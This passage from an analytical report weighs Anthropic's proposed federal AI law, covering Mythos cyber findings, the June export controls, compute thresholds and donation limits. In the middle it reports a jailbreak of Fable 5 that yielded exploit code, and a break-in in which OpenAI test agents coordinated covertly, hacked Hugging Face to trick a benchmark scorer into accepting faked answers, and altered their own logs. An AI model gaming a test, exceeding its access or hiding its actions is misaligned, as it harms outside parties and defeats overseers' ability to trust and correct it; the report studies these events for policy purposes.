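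The draft compares fairly well with the laws that states had already passed. It would require outside evaluations about twice a year, while Illinois requires one audit a year and California and New York require none. It would apply to models trained with a tenth of the compute that the state laws set as their threshold, and it would create a federal procedure for suspending models. A defender of Anthropic could reasonably say that the draft is stronger overall than any of the three state laws.

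The comparison looks worse for the draft over time. States can amend their laws every year, and Hashim expects stronger ones soon. The draft would have stopped states from doing this on its three subjects, and it gave no federal agency the power to update the rules. A federal law that was stronger than state laws in 2026 could be weaker by 2028 than the laws states would have had without it.

The draft also fell short of the Advanced AI Framework, whose strongest measures Anthropic had set as its minimum for preempting state law. One of those measures was an agency that could act when an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The Framework made it optional to require the agency to go to court for every remedy, but the draft included that requirement and also required the risk to be imminent. By Anthropic's standard, the safeguards were too weak to justify any preemption, so narrowing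 the preemption clause would not have been enough to fix the draft.

Cimino defended including any preemption on political grounds, saying that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing a law that constrains neither federal nor state regulation. Amodei has since moved further from that bargain. In the December post he repeated his November essay's call for a federal minimum, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, connects with the Democrats' coming control of both chambers of Congress. He said Anthropic would support state and federal bills that fit its principles, or try to change those that don't. The FRONTIER Act, the bill Anthropic's critics prefer, sets a maximum on the three subjects it covers, so Anthropic will have to ask for less preemption than that bill contains if it keeps to this position.

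## Whether the Mythos findings support the case for new law

Anthropic wrote in its July statement that Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws, including "some in every major operating system and browser", and that such models could threaten hospitals and the energy grid in the wrong hands. Outside experts have confirmed many of the flaws, but Anthropic's case for a law that lets the government block models also depends on several other premises.

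### What the model found

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic looked for both. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked Claude, more or less, to find a security vulnerability. Claude rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one. Separate copies of the model then read the files, ran the program to test their guesses, and wrote up what they found with a demonstration. A final copy judged whether each bug was real and important.

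The oldest bug among the Mythos findings was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could crash an OpenBSD machine remotely by sending it a number so far out of range that the system's arithmetic overflowed. The thousand runs that found this bug cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), this skill worried Anthropic most and was a main reason it limited the model's release.

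In April, the claim of "thousands" of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. Security contractors had checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck compared the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers of the affected software had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers usually know best whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, so Claude probably overstates the danger, but half of several thousand would still be a lot of serious flaws.

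The AI Security Institute, a British government body, also tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also took over a simulated company network through a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and that its performance against strong defenses was still unknown. These results fall well short of showing that the model could bring down an energy grid.

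### How Project Glasswing limited access

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software and reported flaws to the maintainers.

Project Glasswing started with about 50 partners, who had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) reported that about 200 firms then had access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme and created three tiers for vetted security teams (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting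 AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, 2026). By then, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

### From software flaws to a federal law

Anthropic's argument holds only if the model gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere, and if they can use it faster than defenders can repair their software. It also requires that some developers would probably release such a model carelessly unless the law stopped them, that tests can reveal the danger in advance, and that blocking a release would keep the capability from attackers for long enough to matter. Finally, it requires that the government's existing powers are inadequate.

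The best independent comparison with other models is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some early comparisons rated the two models equal, partly because testers used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview.

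Epoch AI found less evidence of a leap in finding flaws. Glasswing partners found far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than the earlier tools.

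Anthropic's July statement relies on the number of flaws that Mythos Preview found. It doesn't mention exploits, which are stronger evidence because the model's advantage there is much clearer.

A lead of about seven months means that one company's restraint can't protect the public for long, because other developers will soon have similar models and may be less careful. That supports the case for a law, but the short lead also limits what blocking a model could achieve, since a US agency can't recall a foreign open-weight model. Blocking would mostly give defenders time, which helps only if they can use it to fix their software.

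### More flaws, few known attacks and slow repairs

The standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities gained 45% more new entries, known as CVEs, in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Epoch AI found that high- and critical-severity CVEs for 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

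Attacks rose much more slowly. Garrity counted 10% more newly exploited vulnerabilities than in the previous six months, a total equal to about 1.4% of the new CVEs. Attackers exploited roughly 200 vulnerabilities within a month of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. They had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) found that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of the year improved on existing methods rather than running autonomously.

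These figures are good evidence against claims that AI had already caused a wave of successful attacks. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if criminals had Mythos Preview, because Anthropic kept it from them throughout the period. In addition, the exploitation figures count published flaws, but an attacker with a powerful model could look for flaws nobody else knows about.

Repairs have been slow. Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for the open-source flaws that its models find:

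| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. It counts 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. Garrity had already noticed in September that the ledger showed far fewer fixes than Anthropic's headline figure, and he suspected that nobody had reviewed it properly.

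VulnCheck is right about the backlog, but comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings makes the patching record look worse than it is. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported, and by Anthropic's figures they have patched about one in eight of those reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own software.

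The 94.2% confirmation rate should also be read with care because it counts real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't think are worth fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. VulnCheck says this shifts the work of checking onto maintainers, and that curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

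The backlog partly supports Anthropic's warning because it shows that AI can find flaws faster than people repair them. If anyone could use a model like Mythos Preview without safeguards, attackers could search for the many flaws that remain unrepaired. But blocking a model doesn't fix software, so the backlog is at least as good an argument for giving maintainers more money and staff.

Blocking also has a downside for defenders. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks that frontier models took under three weeks to do a year's worth of its penetration testing, in which a company attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, though they warn that attackers could benefit first. Garrity thinks giving defenders access is more likely to help them than to help attackers.

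### The export controls of June 2026

The government took two of Anthropic's models out of use in June without any new law. Anthropic had released a newer model in two versions on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that passed risky questions to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners.

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either version, including those who worked for the company or lived in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The shutdown affected the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos 5, according to Nextgov's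 *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

The order came after Amazon researchers found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, but outsiders had little other evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

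Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal basis for the order, an "is-informed" letter telling a particular company that it needs an export licence. Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a separate regulation that allows a licence requirement when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

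Mayer Brown considers the order new in both its target and its reach. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also said in published opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill to let it regulate remote access was still pending in Congress. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the order covered all foreigners worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

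On 26 June the Commerce Department eased the controls, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 organisations and allowing the company's foreign employees to use it. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5, the public version, was due back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had been offline for 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the department had evaluated the risk of the models falling into the wrong hands.

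By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

### Did the existing powers suffice?

The government acted three days after the release and obtained a technical fix and a promise of earlier testing. It also got OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Someone who thinks current law is adequate can reasonably cite these actions as evidence that officials can already stop a model they consider dangerous.

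But the export controls protected the public from American attackers only by accident, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. Otherwise, it could have kept serving American citizens in the United States, including criminals. Export controls also would not stop American employees from running a dangerous model inside a company, and a court might decide that Commerce never had the authority to issue the order.

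The order shows that existing powers can be too strong as well as too weak. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the government withdrew a product from a very large number of people over a capability competitors already sold. In its June statement, the company said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security warned that without broader safety rules, Commerce might have to keep using private, one-off orders.

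The episode therefore supports a defined procedure more than it supports a more severe power. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a procedure. Both the draft bill and the FRONTIER Act require proof of an imminent catastrophe, and that requirement would probably have kept Fable 5 on sale.

More testing alone would not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic says that it, the US government, the AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release. They had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government steps in. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use in an attack, and how easy they are to discover. A law that required tests without setting such a standard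 would leave officials and developers to argue about the results.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence than Mythos for some kinds of regulation, because the AI agents caused harm without any human attacker asking them to. OpenAI accepted responsibility for it on 21 July, the same day Anthropic published its second donation statement, which doesn't mention the break-in.

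OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit known software flaws. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The agents turned an OpenAI file-sharing system into a message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged 70,000 messages. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face between 8 and 13 July. The agents had already found a way to fake the answers. According to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting the fakes. They also altered records of what they had done.

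OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not have helped during that week. A test required before public release might not have helped either, because an unreleased research prototype led the attack and the agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

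The break-in therefore supports rules on how companies monitor and contain models inside their laboratories. The Advanced AI Framework covers internal models in its risk reports, but a power that only blocks releases would not address this danger. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security rules may not be enough.

The investigation also shows the limits of voluntary scrutiny. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. That is unusually open, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July and did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents at every AI company, and says Anthropic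 has also reported agents escaping their test environments.

### Does Anthropic gain by calling its product dangerous?

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models and complains that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without releasing the details.

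A company that warns that its model is too dangerous for general release also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. Anthropic had something to gain from this in 2026. Wingrove and Metz reported that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its latest valuation was above $900 billion.

Anthropic's descriptions of the danger have also suited its needs at the time. In June, when it wanted Fable 5 back on sale, it stressed that other models could do what the jailbreak had revealed. In July, when it was arguing for regulation, it warned that models like Mythos Preview could threaten hospitals. Both statements can be true, because the first was about what got past Fable 5's safeguards and the second was about what a model could do if misused. But because both suited the company, there is good reason to look for evidence from outside it.

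That evidence supports what Schneier says about finding flaws more than what he says about writing exploits. Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities "aren't just 'hype'", and the AI Security Institute got its results from its own tests. Garrity, who thinks the impact so far has been "real but modest", also says the risk is not imaginary. A desire for publicity doesn't explain everything Anthropic did. Limiting access to Mythos Preview meant giving up sales, and the warnings may have made officials quicker to order the newer models offline.

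Anthropic has published cryptographic fingerprints of many of its findings, so that when it releases the details, outsiders can check that it hasn't changed them. This answers only part of Schneier's complaint, since a fingerprint can't show whether a flaw is serious. Required testing by independent evaluators would do more, because the evaluators could also report that a model was less dangerous than its developer claimed.

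## Who would have to obey the rules, and at what cost

In February Anthropic denied that it wanted to hold back smaller developers. Amodei went further in August. According to Kahn, he said the rules were meant to slow the frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage, because companies with low revenue and spending would be exempt.

How far this is true depends on who counts as a covered developer, which the proposals define differently. The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since issued a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

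| Text and tier | Whom it covers | Main duties at that tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI Framework | Developers of models above 10^25 operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | All duties, including testing, risk reports, outside evaluation and security |
| Draft bill, lower tier | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25 operations | Probably lighter than the upper tier's |
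| Draft bill, upper tier | Frontier developers that also meet a $500 million revenue test | Safety plans, incident reports and paid outside evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, and registration with a fee |
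| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |
| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Basic transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days |
| California's SB 53, large developers | Those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | A published safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk |

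The U.S. House bill text gives the FRONTIER Act's threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. This is clearly a typo for 10²⁶, the figure in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

Under Anthropic's framework, a start-up that trains a large model but has modest revenue and spending would have no duties. The draft bill was supposed to represent that framework, but it would cover such companies too. As Rijo describes it, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run above 10^25 operations, even if it earns nothing. Smaller developers would probably have lighter duties, since Rijo's summary assigns the main ones to "the biggest AI labs".

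In its 2025 proposal *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic suggested example thresholds for a large company of about $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, and asked start-ups for their views. By June 2026 it had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, which favours smaller developers. But the compute threshold in the framework and the draft bill is a tenth of the one in SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

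The FRONTIER Act, which Anthropic didn't write, is in some ways harder on young companies. A company would fall into its large tier if it averaged at least about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in AI spending. A privately held company in that tier would have to name everyone who had owned 5% or more of it at any time in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company would only have to name owners of 50% or more. The act would also let the government fine any frontier developer up to $1 million a day for each violation of the reporting rules, while SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

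### How much training crosses the line

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve the parameters.

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below every threshold in the table. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on the same text uses about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the draft bill's threshold but below California's. Meta released open-weight models of roughly these sizes in 2024.

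Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. For example, V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses just 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about half that of the 70-billion-parameter model.

Training costs give a better idea of which companies could cross each line. Suppose a company rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour each and gets 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each one. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, while reaching 10^26 would cost about $140 million. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments, but a well-funded start-up could still cross the draft bill's line and would have much more trouble crossing California's.

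### Which developers are above it

Developers generally don't have to publish their training compute, and the leading ones have mostly stopped, so any count is an estimate. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring the government to publish a list of registered large developers.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. Their developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and the French company Mistral. Of these seven, only Mistral fell below both of the framework's financial thresholds in 2025. Meta, Nvidia and Mistral had each released the weights of a model trained with over 10^25 operations. The number of companies with such models has probably grown since, because training has become cheaper and the leading models have become larger.

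Far fewer developers are above the 10^26 threshold. The leading models of late 2026 used about 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are almost certainly over the threshold. Epoch AI had put xAI over it by 2025, and none of these four companies is small. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule with the same threshold and expected it to cover at most 15 companies, including owners of large computing clusters.

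In The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Representative Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the act focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", which is accurate for now. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* similarly found that Anthropic's framework would cover a small number of companies. It is less certain how many companies the draft bill's lower tier would cover, because that tier has no financial test to exclude small ones.

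The rules would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. Both federal bills apply to companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese company with American customers. But the government can't easily fine a company that has no staff or assets in the United States and only posts its weights online. An American start-up releasing a similar model would have to comply. The strongest Chinese open-weight models of 2025 were below 10^25 by the usual formula, although some newer ones have probably passed it.

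### How fine-tuning counts

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. The FRONTIER Act, the draft bill and SB 53 all add the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting one long run into several short ones. The usual formula can understate the legal total because it covers only the original run. A developer that used 8 × 10^24 operations in that run could cross the draft bill's threshold by adding only reinforcement learning.

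The same rule could create a problem for companies that build on other people's models. Suppose a start-up downloads the 405-billion-parameter model and spends 10^22 operations adapting it to legal work. That adds less than a thousandth to the compute, but the total is still 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Read literally, the draft's definition makes the adapted model a frontier model, and the start-up might count as having trained it. A court could reasonably decide that only the original developer "trained" the model, but a small company wouldn't want to pay for a lawsuit to settle the question.

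This matters much less at 10^26, because few open-weight models were trained with that much compute. The European Commission's guidance on the EU's AI Act addresses the problem by generally treating a company as the provider of a modified model only if modifying it took more than a third as much compute as training the original. A similar rule in an American bill would exempt nearly all start-ups that adapt existing models.

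The FRONTIER Act also counts releasing a model's weights as a "substantial modification" if the release makes a new risk assessment necessary. A developer that sold access to a model and later let people download it could therefore owe a second transparency report. This is a small burden and a sensible requirement, given the added risk of open weights. The under secretary in charge would have 180 days to write rules on which changes count.

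### What happens as training gets cheaper

Over time, a fixed compute threshold can come to cover too many models or too few. As chips improve, more companies can afford to cross it. If chips provide 30% more computation per dollar each year, the $14 million run in the earlier example would cost about $4 million after five years. Small companies could then train models that would legally count as frontier models, even if they were far behind the best ones.

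But better training methods and distillation from larger models also let developers build more capable models with less compute, so a model below the threshold could be as dangerous as earlier models above it. LawAI warned California of both errors in 2025 and recommended making thresholds easy to update. It still preferred a compute threshold to one based on developer size for the time being.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. That protects small companies as training becomes cheaper, but only Congress could extend the rules to a dangerous model trained with little compute. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the coverage criteria every year, and says a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions each year,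 and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

The draft bill looks worst on this point because it grants no rulemaking power. Unless it makes an exception for the thresholds, Congress would have to make all changes to them.

### What compliance would cost

The few published estimates of the cost mostly cover paperwork. The Commerce Department expected companies to spend about 5,000 hours a year in total on reporting under its 2024 proposal, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 of them. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked several language models how long it would take to comply with New York's RAISE Act in its original, stricter form. The estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, and fewer afterwards. At an assumed $150 an hour, the first year would cost $165,000 to $420,000.

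Chatbots' estimates suggest that disclosure is cheap for anyone who can afford a $140 million training run, though they are a poor substitute for companies' accounts. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* similarly treats the large labs' support for Illinois's SB 315 as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be onerous. A cost that is minor for OpenAI could still be serious for a start-up.

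The framework's security and evaluation duties would probably cost much more than writing reports, though nobody has published a reliable estimate. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest $1 billion or more in embedded evaluation. This suggests that intensive evaluation could cost many times more than paperwork, although the figure isn't what one developer would spend to comply.

As an illustration, suppose the full set of duties costs every covered developer $5 million a year:

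| Invented company | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Covered by Anthropic's framework? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small developer | $20 million | 25% | No, unless it spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Developer just above the threshold | $600 million | 0.8% | Yes, if its model is large enough |
| Leading developer | $30 billion | 0.02% | Yes, if its model is large enough |

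The exemption matters so much because the cost would ruin the small developer. The company with $600 million in revenue would pay 0.8% of it, a share 50 times larger than the leader's. That would favour the leader slightly, but it probably wouldn't decide which of them survives.

Revenue can also be a misleading measure of the burden on a young AI company. A start-up that had just entered the FRONTIER Act's large tier, with $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending, would pay about 30% of its revenue to comply, but only 1.5% of its spending. Its investors would already be covering far larger losses.

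### Sacks's objection to the threshold

Sacks had warned in August that AI rules could start with an industry body that regulates itself and eventually become mandatory, putting open models at a disadvantage. He called this a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

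Sacks made his objection more precise when the draft bill leaked in October, writing that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that 10^25 operations was about one-hundredth of the computation used for the leading models, and that well-funded labs could absorb the fixed costs more easily than small ones.

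Sacks is right about the size of the gap. Anthropic's best reply is that its framework bases the thresholds on current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, not on how much the most advanced models use. A developer using 10^25 operations in 2026 can also build a much better model than one using the same amount in 2023. That is a good reason not to raise the threshold automatically whenever leading developers train a bigger model. But Anthropic would need to show that models just above 10^25 can do serious harm, and its main evidence, Claude Mythos Preview, was among the most capable models in the world when it was announced.

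"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for now, because most AI start-ups never train a large model of their own. The prediction is most likely to come true through the fine-tuning rule. If adapting someone else's large model made a company a frontier developer, thousands of businesses might have to ask a lawyer whether the law applied to them. The law would also cover more companies over time as training costs fell.

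The July FRONTIER Act also has a tier with no financial test, though its compute threshold is ten times higher. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, included a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. King's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* praises the July bill for relying on licensed evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, which should make its rules easier to adapt as methods change.

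### Whether the rules favour Anthropic over small rivals

The charge that Anthropic wants to use the fixed costs of regulation against start-ups is weak when applied to its published framework or to SB 53. Most of the companies that would carry the expensive duties under either one are as large as Anthropic or larger, and the small developers least able to afford those duties are exempt. Anthropic would also have had little reason to raise its suggested revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million if it had wanted to burden start-ups.

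The charge is stronger against the draft bill. A start-up that spent $14 million on a training run could be regulated as a frontier developer before it had sold anything. The burden would be modest if its only duties were to produce a report and give prompt notice of serious incidents. If it also had to pay for outside evaluation, a $5 million evaluation would cost more than a third as much as the training run.

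Open-weight developers have the best reason to worry, and not only about compliance costs. After Amodei defended Anthropic's record in December, some social media users asked whether the company's strategy would put open-source competitors at a disadvantage, EconoTimes reported. The same thresholds apply to open and closed models, but an open-weight developer couldn't fully comply with an order to withdraw a model. For large companies such as Meta and Nvidia, that legal risk discourages publishing weights more than the price of an audit does.

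When it revises the draft, Anthropic could answer most of the objection about small companies by applying the framework's revenue and spending tests to every duty and exempting companies that make only minor changes to someone else's model. Neither change would let a leading lab avoid evaluation, so they would reduce safety very little.

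## Whether the donations can be kept out of elections

Anthropic wrote in July that both of its donations were only for Public First Action's public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence any federal, state or local election. By then the nonprofit had passed millions of dollars to its super PACs. Those transfers are consistent with Anthropic's statement if the money came from other donors. The nonprofit doesn't name its donors, so outsiders can check only whether the amounts make that possible.

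### When the limit became public

The February announcement mentions no such limit. Anthropic wrote that Public First Action would support public education about AI, but also that there were few organised efforts to mobilise "people and politicians" who understood the stakes. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a political action committee backed by Anthropic was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in Manhattan.

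In mid-April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* quoted a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". The company disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. For two months, neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected a series of prominent articles, including Transformer's own, that treated the money as campaign funding.

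Transformer argues that the misunderstanding helped Public First Action. Politicians and other donors thought one of the richest AI companies was paying for its campaigns, so they saw the group as a match for Leading the Future. Transformer suspected that the group was a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money. That turned out to be wrong, since the linked super PACs later spent more than $26 million on races.

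The April statement covered only federal elections, while the July one added state and local elections and applied the broader restriction to both donations. Anthropic may have tightened the terms of the first donation, or the spokesperson may have described them imprecisely in April.

### Who enforces it

Anthropic had a legal reason to restrict the money. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)*, a contractor may not give to federal candidates, parties or political committees, including super PACs, or to anyone else "for any political purpose or use". The ban doesn't apply to state or local elections, so Anthropic's July limit goes further than this law requires.

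The ban is easy to get around, because a contractor can give to a 501(c)(4) that then funds a super PAC. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* described this route before Anthropic had announced any gift. Craig Holman, who works on campaign finance for the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the paper that earmarking a gift to the nonprofit for a super PAC would still break the law, but that the FEC tends to "look the other way". Even for an open violation, the fine can be small. The FEC fined one contractor, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 over a $300,000 donation to a super PAC.

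The AI company Perplexity, also a contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a technically separate entity, according to Transformer.

The FEC checks the super PACs' reports, but mostly for matters other than who funds the nonprofit behind them. On 1 July it asked Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm, about late spending reports, donated production work for an ad, and an advertising purchase that didn't match between two filings. It did not ask who had given money to the nonprofit. In its *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)* (2026), the committee promised better procedures to address the late reports and blamed the FEC's filing software for the other two problems.

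In practice, the limit depends on how Public First Action keeps its books and whether Anthropic is willing to enforce its terms. If the group broke them, Anthropic could refuse to give again and might be able to sue. Anthropic didn't say in its July statement whether the group keeps the money in a separate account or whether an auditor checks it. Publishing the gift agreement and a yearly audit would cost little and answer most doubts about direct use of the money in elections.

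### Where the super PACs' money came from

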